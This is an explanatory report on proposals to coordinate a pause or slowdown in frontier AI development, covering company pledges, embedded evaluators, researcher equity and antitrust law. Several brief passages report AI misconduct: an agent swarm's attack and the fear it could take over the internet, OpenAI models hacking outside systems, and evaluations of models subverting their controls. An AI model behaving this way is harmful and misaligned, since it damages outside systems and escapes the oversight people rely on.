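Anthropic moved furthest from an unconditional promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing training whenever its models outgrew its ability to keep them safe. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. Under the new version, the company would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If it were in second place, it would not have to wait, however dangerous its model was. In November Amodei also promised, without mentioning rivals, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince him of this.

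In an assurance game, a company that publicly promises to hold back as long as the others do gives its rivals a reason to hold back too. But the companies' actual conditions let each one relax its commitments if a rival behaves badly, and each judges for itself whether the rival has. One careless release, or one that looks careless from outside, could lead several companies to loosen their frameworks at once. None of these clauses obliges a company to stop because a rival has stopped.

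### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme to supply that missing link. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), they proposed that the discovery of a dangerous ability in one company's model should lead all the participating companies to pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
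3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related activities of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme's main attraction is that developers would lose less by being honest. Today, a developer that finds something alarming in its own model must choose between hiding it and pausing while its rivals catch up. If the rivals pause as well, the developer loses much less of its lead, so it has less reason to avoid looking for problems.

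Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The weakest relies on public pressure to make each developer pause voluntarily. In another, developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all pause. In a third, several developers hire the same auditor to test their models, and all agree to pause if any one model fails. The strongest is a law that requires developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities. They thought the scheme was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

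The scheme is hardest on companies that are behind. If the leader's model fails a test, a company with a weaker model has to halt work that has not yet produced anything dangerous, and it may see the halt as protecting the leader. The word "related" in the third step is also open to dispute. A rival could claim its training method differed from the one used for the failed model, and only someone with access to both companies' research could judge whether that was true.

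The Hugging Face incident would have been an obvious occasion for such a pause. In September, Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is close to the reasoning behind the third step. But the companies had no agreement that required the others to pause after OpenAI's discovery.

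### The July letter

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. According to Axios, it was the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, employees from several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*.

The signatories write that there is "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to do so. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask any company to slow down now.

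That restraint helped the letter attract people who disagree about what should happen next. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the organisers for separating preparation from action and for avoiding the word "pause". The same choices drew criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Soares thought the statement decent but said it was "softpedaling" the danger. He objected most sharply to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought assumed that AI was a good thing that needed a little extra care. He considered "address emerging risks" the strongest of the letter's three reasons for buying time, but ambiguous, since a signatory could take it to mean preventing human extinction while a reader took it to mean fixing today's security failures.

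The number of signatories rose quickly. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the count on the first day, 28 July, when some signatories had withheld their names. It soon passed 1,171 and then 1,224, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by early August. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening:

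| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | about 4% |

These figures are rough because Trask counted company names on the letter's website and took the staff totals from LinkedIn, which include salespeople, lawyers and anyone else who lists the company as an employer. The share among researchers was probably higher. People also had only a day to decide, so not signing is little evidence of what someone thought. A substantial number of Meta employees signed too, but notably nobody from xAI, Elon Musk's company, did.

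The seniority of the signatories makes the letter more significant than the percentages do. Amodei signed it, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Both companies then endorsed it. OpenAI said that acceleration might "at some point in the future" be so rapid that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

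That makes it harder to see the letter as a revolt by employees against their managers. People who could have delayed a training run asked the government to help them do it collectively. One explanation, which experts gave to Nolan, is that no company can credibly slow down on its own, and that the companies want a neutral body to hold them all to the same rules at the same time. Another is that asking for tools required little of the signatories' employers, who lost no revenue and faced no deadline.

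### The September pledges

The next attempt did come with a commitment. On 12 September, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents sacrificed individual members for the success of the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

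The first step in his plan, before any agreement between companies or governments, is for each developer to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes as offices, access badges and company laptops. Banks already do something similar, with government supervisors working among their staff.

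Amodei put evaluators first because, although they do not slow development themselves, they could verify any later promise to slow down, and rivals value a promise more when they can check it. This order also suited Anthropic commercially, because the company could take the first step alone without losing much speed, while the limits on progress waited for an agreement.

Rivals responded within days. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. According to ABC News, he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Musk also agreed that development needed to slow. A hostile editorial, the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), counted Google DeepMind's leadership among those who had joined the call. New York legislators called for a jointly negotiated pacing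 framework, under which no company would have to slow down first.

President Trump was not persuaded, and that week he published a run of posts on Truth Social about winning the AI race. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) applauded the posts. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by early October he had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei's plan relies on the US government for agreements between companies and with other countries, so the rejection left the companies with the part they could do themselves.

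Trump offered an agreement on self-regulation in place of limits. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

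Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, but it created no new regulatory requirements. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said it proved that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu recounts. The four layers concern the safety of models and leave the speed of development to each company. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This may prove the most useful clause for a slowdown, since it gives the companies' leaders a regular reason to talk to each other.

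### What the companies have done since

Anthropic moved first on evaluators. Six days after Amodei's essay, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it. Accenture will have to show that it meets the second condition, given its joint billion-dollar programme with Anthropic.

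Anthropic's arrangement with the nonprofit METR is a stronger test of the pledge. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff have moved into Anthropic's offices. They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report, describes these terms.

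METR used the access Anthropic had granted to assess how far the company was using AI to speed up its own model development. The assessment, published in November, raised concern about how close the leading companies were to recursive self-improvement, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's development was still accelerating two months after it had asked the industry to slow down.

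OpenAI's programme began on 16 November and is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

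Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

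The restriction on conversations matters because evaluators who can speak freely only to approved employees are less likely to hear internal safety warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI did agree that Apollo Research could publicly explain the limits on its work, which at least lets outsiders judge how much to rely on its findings.

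In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the pilot falls short of the September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The Accord requires an outside auditor, while Altman had promised employee-like access, so a company that made both commitments can meet the weaker one and describe that as success.

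Fewer actions directly affect the speed of development. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and he said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz reported that the company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

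This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer slowing down when no rival had agreed to do the same, and it weakens the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. How much it slowed Anthropic is unclear, because the figure comes from the company and the effect depends on how the computing power was used in the meantime. The 14-day wait is a smaller delay. If Anthropic trained such a model every six months, and the wait held up all work on the next one, the cycle would lengthen by about 8 percent. In practice researchers could continue working with their existing models, so the effect would be smaller.

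OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and restricted Astra before the September pledges, in response to a specific failure. It has since published its pretraining loss record, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. Rivals can use the data to see how fast OpenAI's base models are improving, which a pacing agreement would require, but publishing it does not commit OpenAI to any particular pace.

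### Whether a few chief executives could arrange a pause

In April 2026, before any of these attempts, Katja Grace argued that a handful of chief executives could arrange a pause if they tried. Some later events support her. Rivals endorsed Amodei's essay within days, and before that month was over six companies had met and signed a common document. Altman said publicly that OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for Congress. If leaders can agree on outside audits that quickly, the difficulty of bringing a few busy competitors together does not explain why they have not agreed on how fast to develop AI.

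The companies' own employees most often reply that the problem is credibility. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that competitive pressure by default rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Mutual trust is hard even in a group small enough to negotiate, and the Accord's signatories include five developers of frontier models. In Grace's own game with a 50 percent risk of disaster, holding back makes sense for a developer with four independent rivals only if it thinks each of them is less than about 5 percent likely to build. Informal assurances will not bring the estimate that low when Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators have such different access and an audit of safety controls might not reveal a secret training run.

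This objection is stronger against a lasting halt than against a first attempt. Executives could agree on a short pause, watch one another and resume if anyone cheated. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such an arrangement can hold if the others learn of cheating quickly enough, and the existing evaluators could report some of it. A company that cheated would gain only a few weeks before the others found out.

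Chief executives also have less freedom than the argument assumes. They answer to boards and investors, and in Anthropic's case to suppliers who expect hundreds of billions of dollars. An executive who halted development indefinitely might lose the job, and a successor could end the halt. Yet Altman delayed a share sale and Amodei delayed a training run within weeks of one of the largest stock-market debuts, and both still had their jobs at the end of November. Chief executives can evidently impose delays of weeks, but no one yet knows whether they could impose one of a year.

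Another reply is that the executives do not control everyone who matters. Chinese developers have not signed the Accord, and their open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones. A pause among American companies would give those developers time to catch up, although it would also leave them fewer new American models to copy. Wolfe objects for a different reason, arguing that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not individual companies. This objection would apply even to a private pause that worked perfectly.

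How much the companies would lose from a joint pause depends on its length. The American companies are a few months apart, so if all of them delayed their next training runs by the six weeks that Anthropic took alone, their order would stay roughly the same and each would lose less to its rivals than Anthropic risked. They would still lose some revenue and up to six weeks of their lead over China. A two-year pause would risk the whole lead, along with the growth that their investors have already paid for.

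## What a slowdown would cost AI researchers

AI companies' employees hold much of the wealth that a long pause would put at risk. When Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, its staff's options and restricted stock were worth about $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That was an average of roughly $44 million for each of its approximately 5,300 employees. A slowdown could therefore cost the researchers who support it more than most people earn in a lifetime.

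### What frontier researchers earn

Salaries make up the smaller part of AI researchers' pay. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) lists base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists. At Anthropic, the median salary for 223 visa-sponsored technical posts in 2025 was $315,000, and the highest for a research engineer was $690,000, according to US Labor Department filings compiled in Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries*.

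Stock is worth much more. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. TechSpot put the cost of the awards at 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 15 percent at Google and 6 percent at Facebook before they went public.

Pay rose this high because developers kept bidding for the same people. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* traces the increase from 2014, when DeepMind's staffing costs were around $345,000 per employee, to about 2023, when packages for top software engineers passed $700,000. Meta later made some offers worth more than $100 million, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). CTech reported that OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses in August 2025, a few worth several million dollars.

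Employees usually earn their stock gradually, which is called vesting. Anyone who resigns keeps the stock that has vested and loses the rest. Many start-ups also have a "cliff", a minimum period before any stock vests. Usually, the first quarter of an award vests after a year (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI had a six-month cliff, according to TechSpot, and dropped it in late 2025, so new employees now start earning stock on their first day. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026.

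The $44 million average at Anthropic is a poor guide to what most employees have. It is a pre-tax figure that probably includes stock employees have not yet earned, and a few early employees raise it a great deal. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that nearly every employee passed $1 million, up to 2,800 passed $10 million, and 600 passed $100 million. If those estimates are right, a typical employee held something like $10 million.

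A slowdown can reduce the value of only the shares that employees still own, and many have already sold some. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. In one sale in October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock. 36氪 reported that around 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. The rest averaged about $8.3 million. OpenAI bought about $7 billion more from current and former staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

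Anthropic's employees have kept more of their stock. In a sale earlier in 2026, they sold less than investors had offered to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the company went public. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Until then, the value of nearly all their stock will depend on investors' view of Anthropic's future.

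### How the cost depends on the kind of slowdown

Researchers could lose salary, share value, their jobs, or the status and interest they get from their work. The likely losses depend on whether a slowdown halts training, limits its speed, or moves staff to safety research or applications.

| Possible loss | Halt to training | Speed limit | Shift to safety or applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Depends on whether the company keeps idle staff | Little change | Need not fall |
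| Equity | Probably falls, and further the longer the halt lasts | Falls if investors had expected faster progress | Could fall, but sales of existing models continue |
| Jobs | At risk for people who train models | Mostly safe | Safe for people who can change field |
| Standing and interest | Main projects stop | Projects take longer | Some experts become beginners |

A company could afford to keep its researchers for some time during a halt. Paying all 5,300 Anthropic employees the median technical salary of $315,000 would cost about $1.7 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion shortly before it went public, so a year of salaries would use a little over 1 percent of it. Computing bills are a bigger threat to jobs than salaries are. But a company that expected the halt to last for years would have little reason to keep a training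 team that had no models to work on.

Losing a job is especially hard for the many researchers in the United States who have H-1B visas, which tie skilled foreign workers to a sponsoring employer. They generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Finding a sponsor would be much harder if every developer stopped hiring at once.

A speed limit would mostly affect researchers' equity. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to rivals if this failed. A limit on automated research would therefore restrict what the company has told shareholders it needs. It is less clear how far the shares would fall, because the limit would also stop rivals from automating their research first, and every company could spend less on training.

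Researchers' pay need not fall if they move to other work at the same company, as in IFP's version of pacing. Some could build applied systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Others could move into safety research, which has plenty of room. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, who signed the July letter, wrote in a comment quoted by Deseret News that fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on reducing AI risks. Still, someone who has spent years making training runs more efficient might have much less to contribute to a new field.

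Money does not replace everything researchers would give up. Grace observes that working out how to build minds is a deep intellectual project that people feel is right to join. Others hope advanced AI will arrive in time to lengthen their lives, which a delay could prevent. Grace thinks narrower AI systems for medicine might provide some of the same benefit, though she acknowledges that others disagree.

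### Quitting alone and slowing together

Suppose a researcher has $4 million in unvested equity and no other shares. If she quits alone, she forfeits all of it, and AI development barely slows because her colleagues take over her work. If instead all the frontier developers slow down together and her company loses 30 percent of its value, she loses $1.2 million.

She might accept the second loss partly because it is smaller, but mainly because it would come with a much larger reduction in risk. Suppose her resignation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten million, and the joint slowdown would reduce it by one in a hundred. Resigning would then cost her $400 billion per percentage point of risk removed, while the joint slowdown would cost her $1.2 million per percentage point. Someone can reasonably refuse the first bargain and accept the second, just as a person who would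 never pay for a flood wall alone might vote for a tax to build one.

If a slowdown cut the share price of a researcher's employer by 30 percent, she would take that loss on her shares even if she quietly kept working at her old pace. She could avoid it only by selling beforehand or by moving to a developer that had not joined the slowdown.

For people who have been at a company longer, by contrast, resigning can cost less than supporting a joint slowdown, at least if they think only about money. A colleague with $10 million in vested shares and $1 million still to vest would lose only the $1 million by quitting, but $3.3 million if a slowdown cut the share price by 30 percent. If he had already sold 45 percent of his vested shares, the most that Anthropic's schedule allows after its 2026 earnings, the slowdown would cost him about $1.95 million. Employees who sell shares before a slowdown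 pass part of the loss to the buyers.

A 30 percent fall would still leave many employees richer than they recently were. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in August 2026, up from $500 billion in October 2025. The fall would reduce its value to about $596 billion, well above the price at which 600 employees had been willing to sell. Recent recruits would do worse. If Anthropic's shares fell 30 percent from $83, they would be worth about $58. An option to buy at $60 would then have no immediate value, while one at $2.91, the average exercise price of staff options, would keep most of its value.

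Researchers acting alone can also move to safety work inside the same company, where they keep their equity and stop contributing directly to faster models. They give up little compared with quitting, but the effect on the pace of development is probably just as small, since someone else can take the vacant post.

### Is lost pay a small price?

If AI might kill everyone, it seems obviously worthwhile for researchers to give up part of a large fortune to reduce that danger. That conclusion depends on the danger being large, restraint reducing it, and the main cost being researchers' pay. Getting researchers to go along would also require persuading them, compensating them or binding them with rules.

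Many researchers accept that the danger is large. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports these results alongside a higher estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10 percent. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic. But the estimates still matter, because the argument is about what these people should give up.

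However large the danger, a selfish researcher gains from a slowdown only if it reduces her own risk of death enough to justify the money she loses. Suppose she would pay $100,000 to reduce that risk by one percentage point. A loss of $1.2 million is then worthwhile only if the slowdown reduces her risk by at least 12 points. If she values the lives of ten other people as much as her own, and the slowdown reduces their risk equally, a reduction of about 1.1 points is enough. Extinction would kill billions, so almost any concern for strangers makes her loss small by comparison, provided the slowdown reduces the risk.

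Grace argues that even a year or two of delay would be valuable, because safety research would continue, public opinion could change and governments that cannot cooperate now might be able to later. But she also gives the opposing argument that safety research may work best on the most advanced systems, so developers should save any delay until they are closer to dangerous ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, says many employees there also fear that a less careful company would take their place.

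The assumption that a slowdown would mainly hurt researchers' pay looks the weakest. IFP warns that slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth, which would hurt people who never owned a share in an AI company. Savers who hold AI stocks could lose money too. So could charities, since Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which Fore says could come to more than $100 billion. At that figure, a 30 percent fall in the equity's value would take over $30 billion from charitable causes. None of this makes a slowdown wrong, but its supporters have to weigh the danger of AI against all these losses, not only the incomes of a few thousand well-paid people.

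Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, feared that regulating to slow research would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replied that many researchers share the advocates' worry about AI, so asking for caution is cooperating with them, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world. The July letter supports her claim that many researchers are worried, although its signatories did not agree to give up any pay. Researchers who remain unpersuaded might accept compensation, or a law could bind them without their consent.

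### What researchers have done so far

Coxon's resignation is the best-known case of a researcher making a sacrifice to object. He had worked for three years on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced on social media that he was leaving and that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

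He had been at Anthropic for only four months, two months short of when any of his stock would vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He did keep equity in OpenAI, which gave him a stake in a rival but also meant he could lose money if his warning encouraged an industry-wide slowdown.

Other researchers have resigned with warnings. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety team in February 2026, saying that it "constantly" faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). Axios notes that several who resigned earlier, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably collected their stock. That fits the arithmetic above, since employees forfeit less by resigning once most of their equity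 has vested. But a few well-known cases cannot establish a pattern, and people who leave quietly don't appear in the news.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei published his call for pacing within days. A single resignation can evidently affect the public debate much more than it affects a company's output, so quitting alone may sometimes achieve more than the illustration assumes. But the effect depends on novelty, and the fiftieth resignation would attract far less attention. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, also complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger.

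The colleagues who agreed with Coxon and stayed may be more typical. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about what Anthropic's employees believe, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men work on safety, and someone who expects AI to be built anyway may sincerely think it better to be inside the company. Senior employees also tend to have the most equity, but that alone doesn't show that money keeps them there.

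Even signing a letter seems to carry some risk. Deseret News reported that at least a quarter of the 1,376 people who had signed the July letter by early August withheld their names. Fear of their current employers is probably not the whole explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Some signatories may have worried about future employers, their immigration status, or unwanted attention. O'Callahan (2026), who signed under his own name, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects that people who look for hidden motives find it disturbing to think the danger is real.

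In surveys, the wider field is less united. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Just over a third chose a slower speed than the current one, slightly more chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current speed. Most of them did not work at frontier developers, and they answered before AI began doing much AI research. The survey also didn't ask what they would give up to get the speed they preferred. It would be much more informative to ask frontier researchers whether they would accept a 30 percent fall in their equity if every rival did the same.

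### Paying people to hold back

Grace suggests that researchers who don't agree with a slowdown might still accept payment to stop. As a precedent, she cites efforts by the physicist Leó Szilárd and others around 1940 to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some physicists sent papers to journals to establish that they had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication. Szilárd also proposed funding scientists who kept their work secret, in place of the credit they would have earned by publishing. Grace is not sure whether anyone ever provided this funding.

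His idea addresses the loss of standing better than the loss of wealth. In a slowdown, a trusted body could record who had discovered a training method and keep the details secret until the method was safe to use, so researchers who held back would not lose the credit. However, frontier developers already publish little and compensate researchers for this with stock, which a research grant would not replace.

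After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments paid its former weapons scientists on a large scale to do civilian research. Many were earning very little, and Western governments feared that states such as Iran and North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which began funding the scientists' civilian work in 1994.

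Some evidence suggests that such programmes worked. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. However, saying they would consider such work may not predict whether scientists would emigrate, and those who won grants may already have differed from the others.

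Deciding whom to pay proved difficult. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed projects in a related Department of Energy programme and reported in 2007 that more than half of the scientists paid through them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. A scheme to pay AI researchers would have the same problem, since many engineers could plausibly say they would otherwise be building frontier models. Generous payments might even attract people to the field just so they could qualify.

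The sums would also be much larger. Post-Soviet programmes could attract people with modest grants because the recipients had so little. Compensating Anthropic's employees for a 30 percent fall in the value of their equity would cost about $70 billion, nearly as much as the company raised when it went public, and much of it would go to people who were already very rich. No government seems likely to agree to that. Replacing the salaries of people who lost their jobs would cost far less, about $1.7 billion a year even if it covered everyone at Anthropic.

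Companies could also protect employees' equity by letting stock continue to vest during a pause, so that nobody lost an award because work had stopped. If the share price fell, they could give employees more shares. Restoring the full value after a 30 percent drop would take about 43 percent more shares, which would dilute other shareholders.

### Where displaced researchers might go

Researchers who lose their work in a slowdown could move to companies outside the agreement, where their unpublished knowledge of training methods would be valuable. Even those concerned about safety might keep building AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a rival in 2021, and Coxon moved from one frontier developer to another before leaving.

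A displaced AI researcher would be most useful to a developer that already has a great deal of computing power, just as a weapons scientist might help a state that already has the necessary materials. A start-up without that computing power could make little use of an expert in very large training runs. The main concern is therefore that researchers would move to established developers in countries that have not joined the slowdown, or to any large American company that stays out. Visa rules could make this worse by forcing some foreign researchers to leave the United States just when developers there had stopped hiring.

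Unvested equity gives researchers an incentive to stay at their company, but a slowdown weakens it. In the earlier illustration, an outside developer would have to offer the researcher $4 million to replace what she would forfeit. If her equity lost 30 percent of its value, the developer would need to offer only $2.8 million, and it could also promise her the work that her own company had stopped. Researchers would have less reason to leave if they were moved to well-paid safety or applied work than if a halt left them idle.

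Participating developers could agree not to hire one another's researchers or to limit researchers' pay. Neither measure would stop an outsider from hiring those researchers, and both could break competition law.

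## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Suppose the leading AI companies agreed not to release any new models for a year. Each could keep charging for its existing models without worrying that a rival would launch a better one. Customers would wait longer for improvements and might pay more in the meantime. Steelmakers or airlines that made an agreement like this would be a cartel, a group of competitors that keeps prices up by limiting what its members sell.

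It is hard to design a joint slowdown that doesn't resemble a cartel. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and a joint slowdown works by removing that threat. Competition law exists largely to preserve the threat, because it pushes companies to offer better and cheaper products.

### The Sherman Act and the engineers' case

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would forbid most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

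Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they refuse to hear any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

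The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some joint rules. The Court still ruled against the NCAA. AI companies would struggle to show a similar need for joint rules, because each can build and sell models without any agreement with the others.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended an ethics rule that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already chosen competition,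 so the Court did not need to decide whether low bids led to dangerous buildings.

An AI company could still argue that joint testing improves its products or makes customers more willing to buy them, but it could not safely argue that competition itself makes AI dangerous, which is the main argument for a coordinated slowdown. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies than to the engineers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on third parties. But a collapsing bridge can also kill third parties, so the companies would have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger changes the legal principle.

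The penalties would make most company lawyers cautious. The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses, often as a class. State attorneys general can sue too, even if federal officials decide not to. If a joint delay cost ten million subscribers $24 each, their $240 million loss would become $720 million in damages, and a court could make any one of the companies pay all of it.

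### European law

A US company that sells its models in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a cap on training runs almost exactly. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

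Like the American rules, Article 101 separates agreements with an anticompetitive object from those that only have anticompetitive effects. But companies can try to justify either kind, which the per se rule does not allow. An agreement can survive if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

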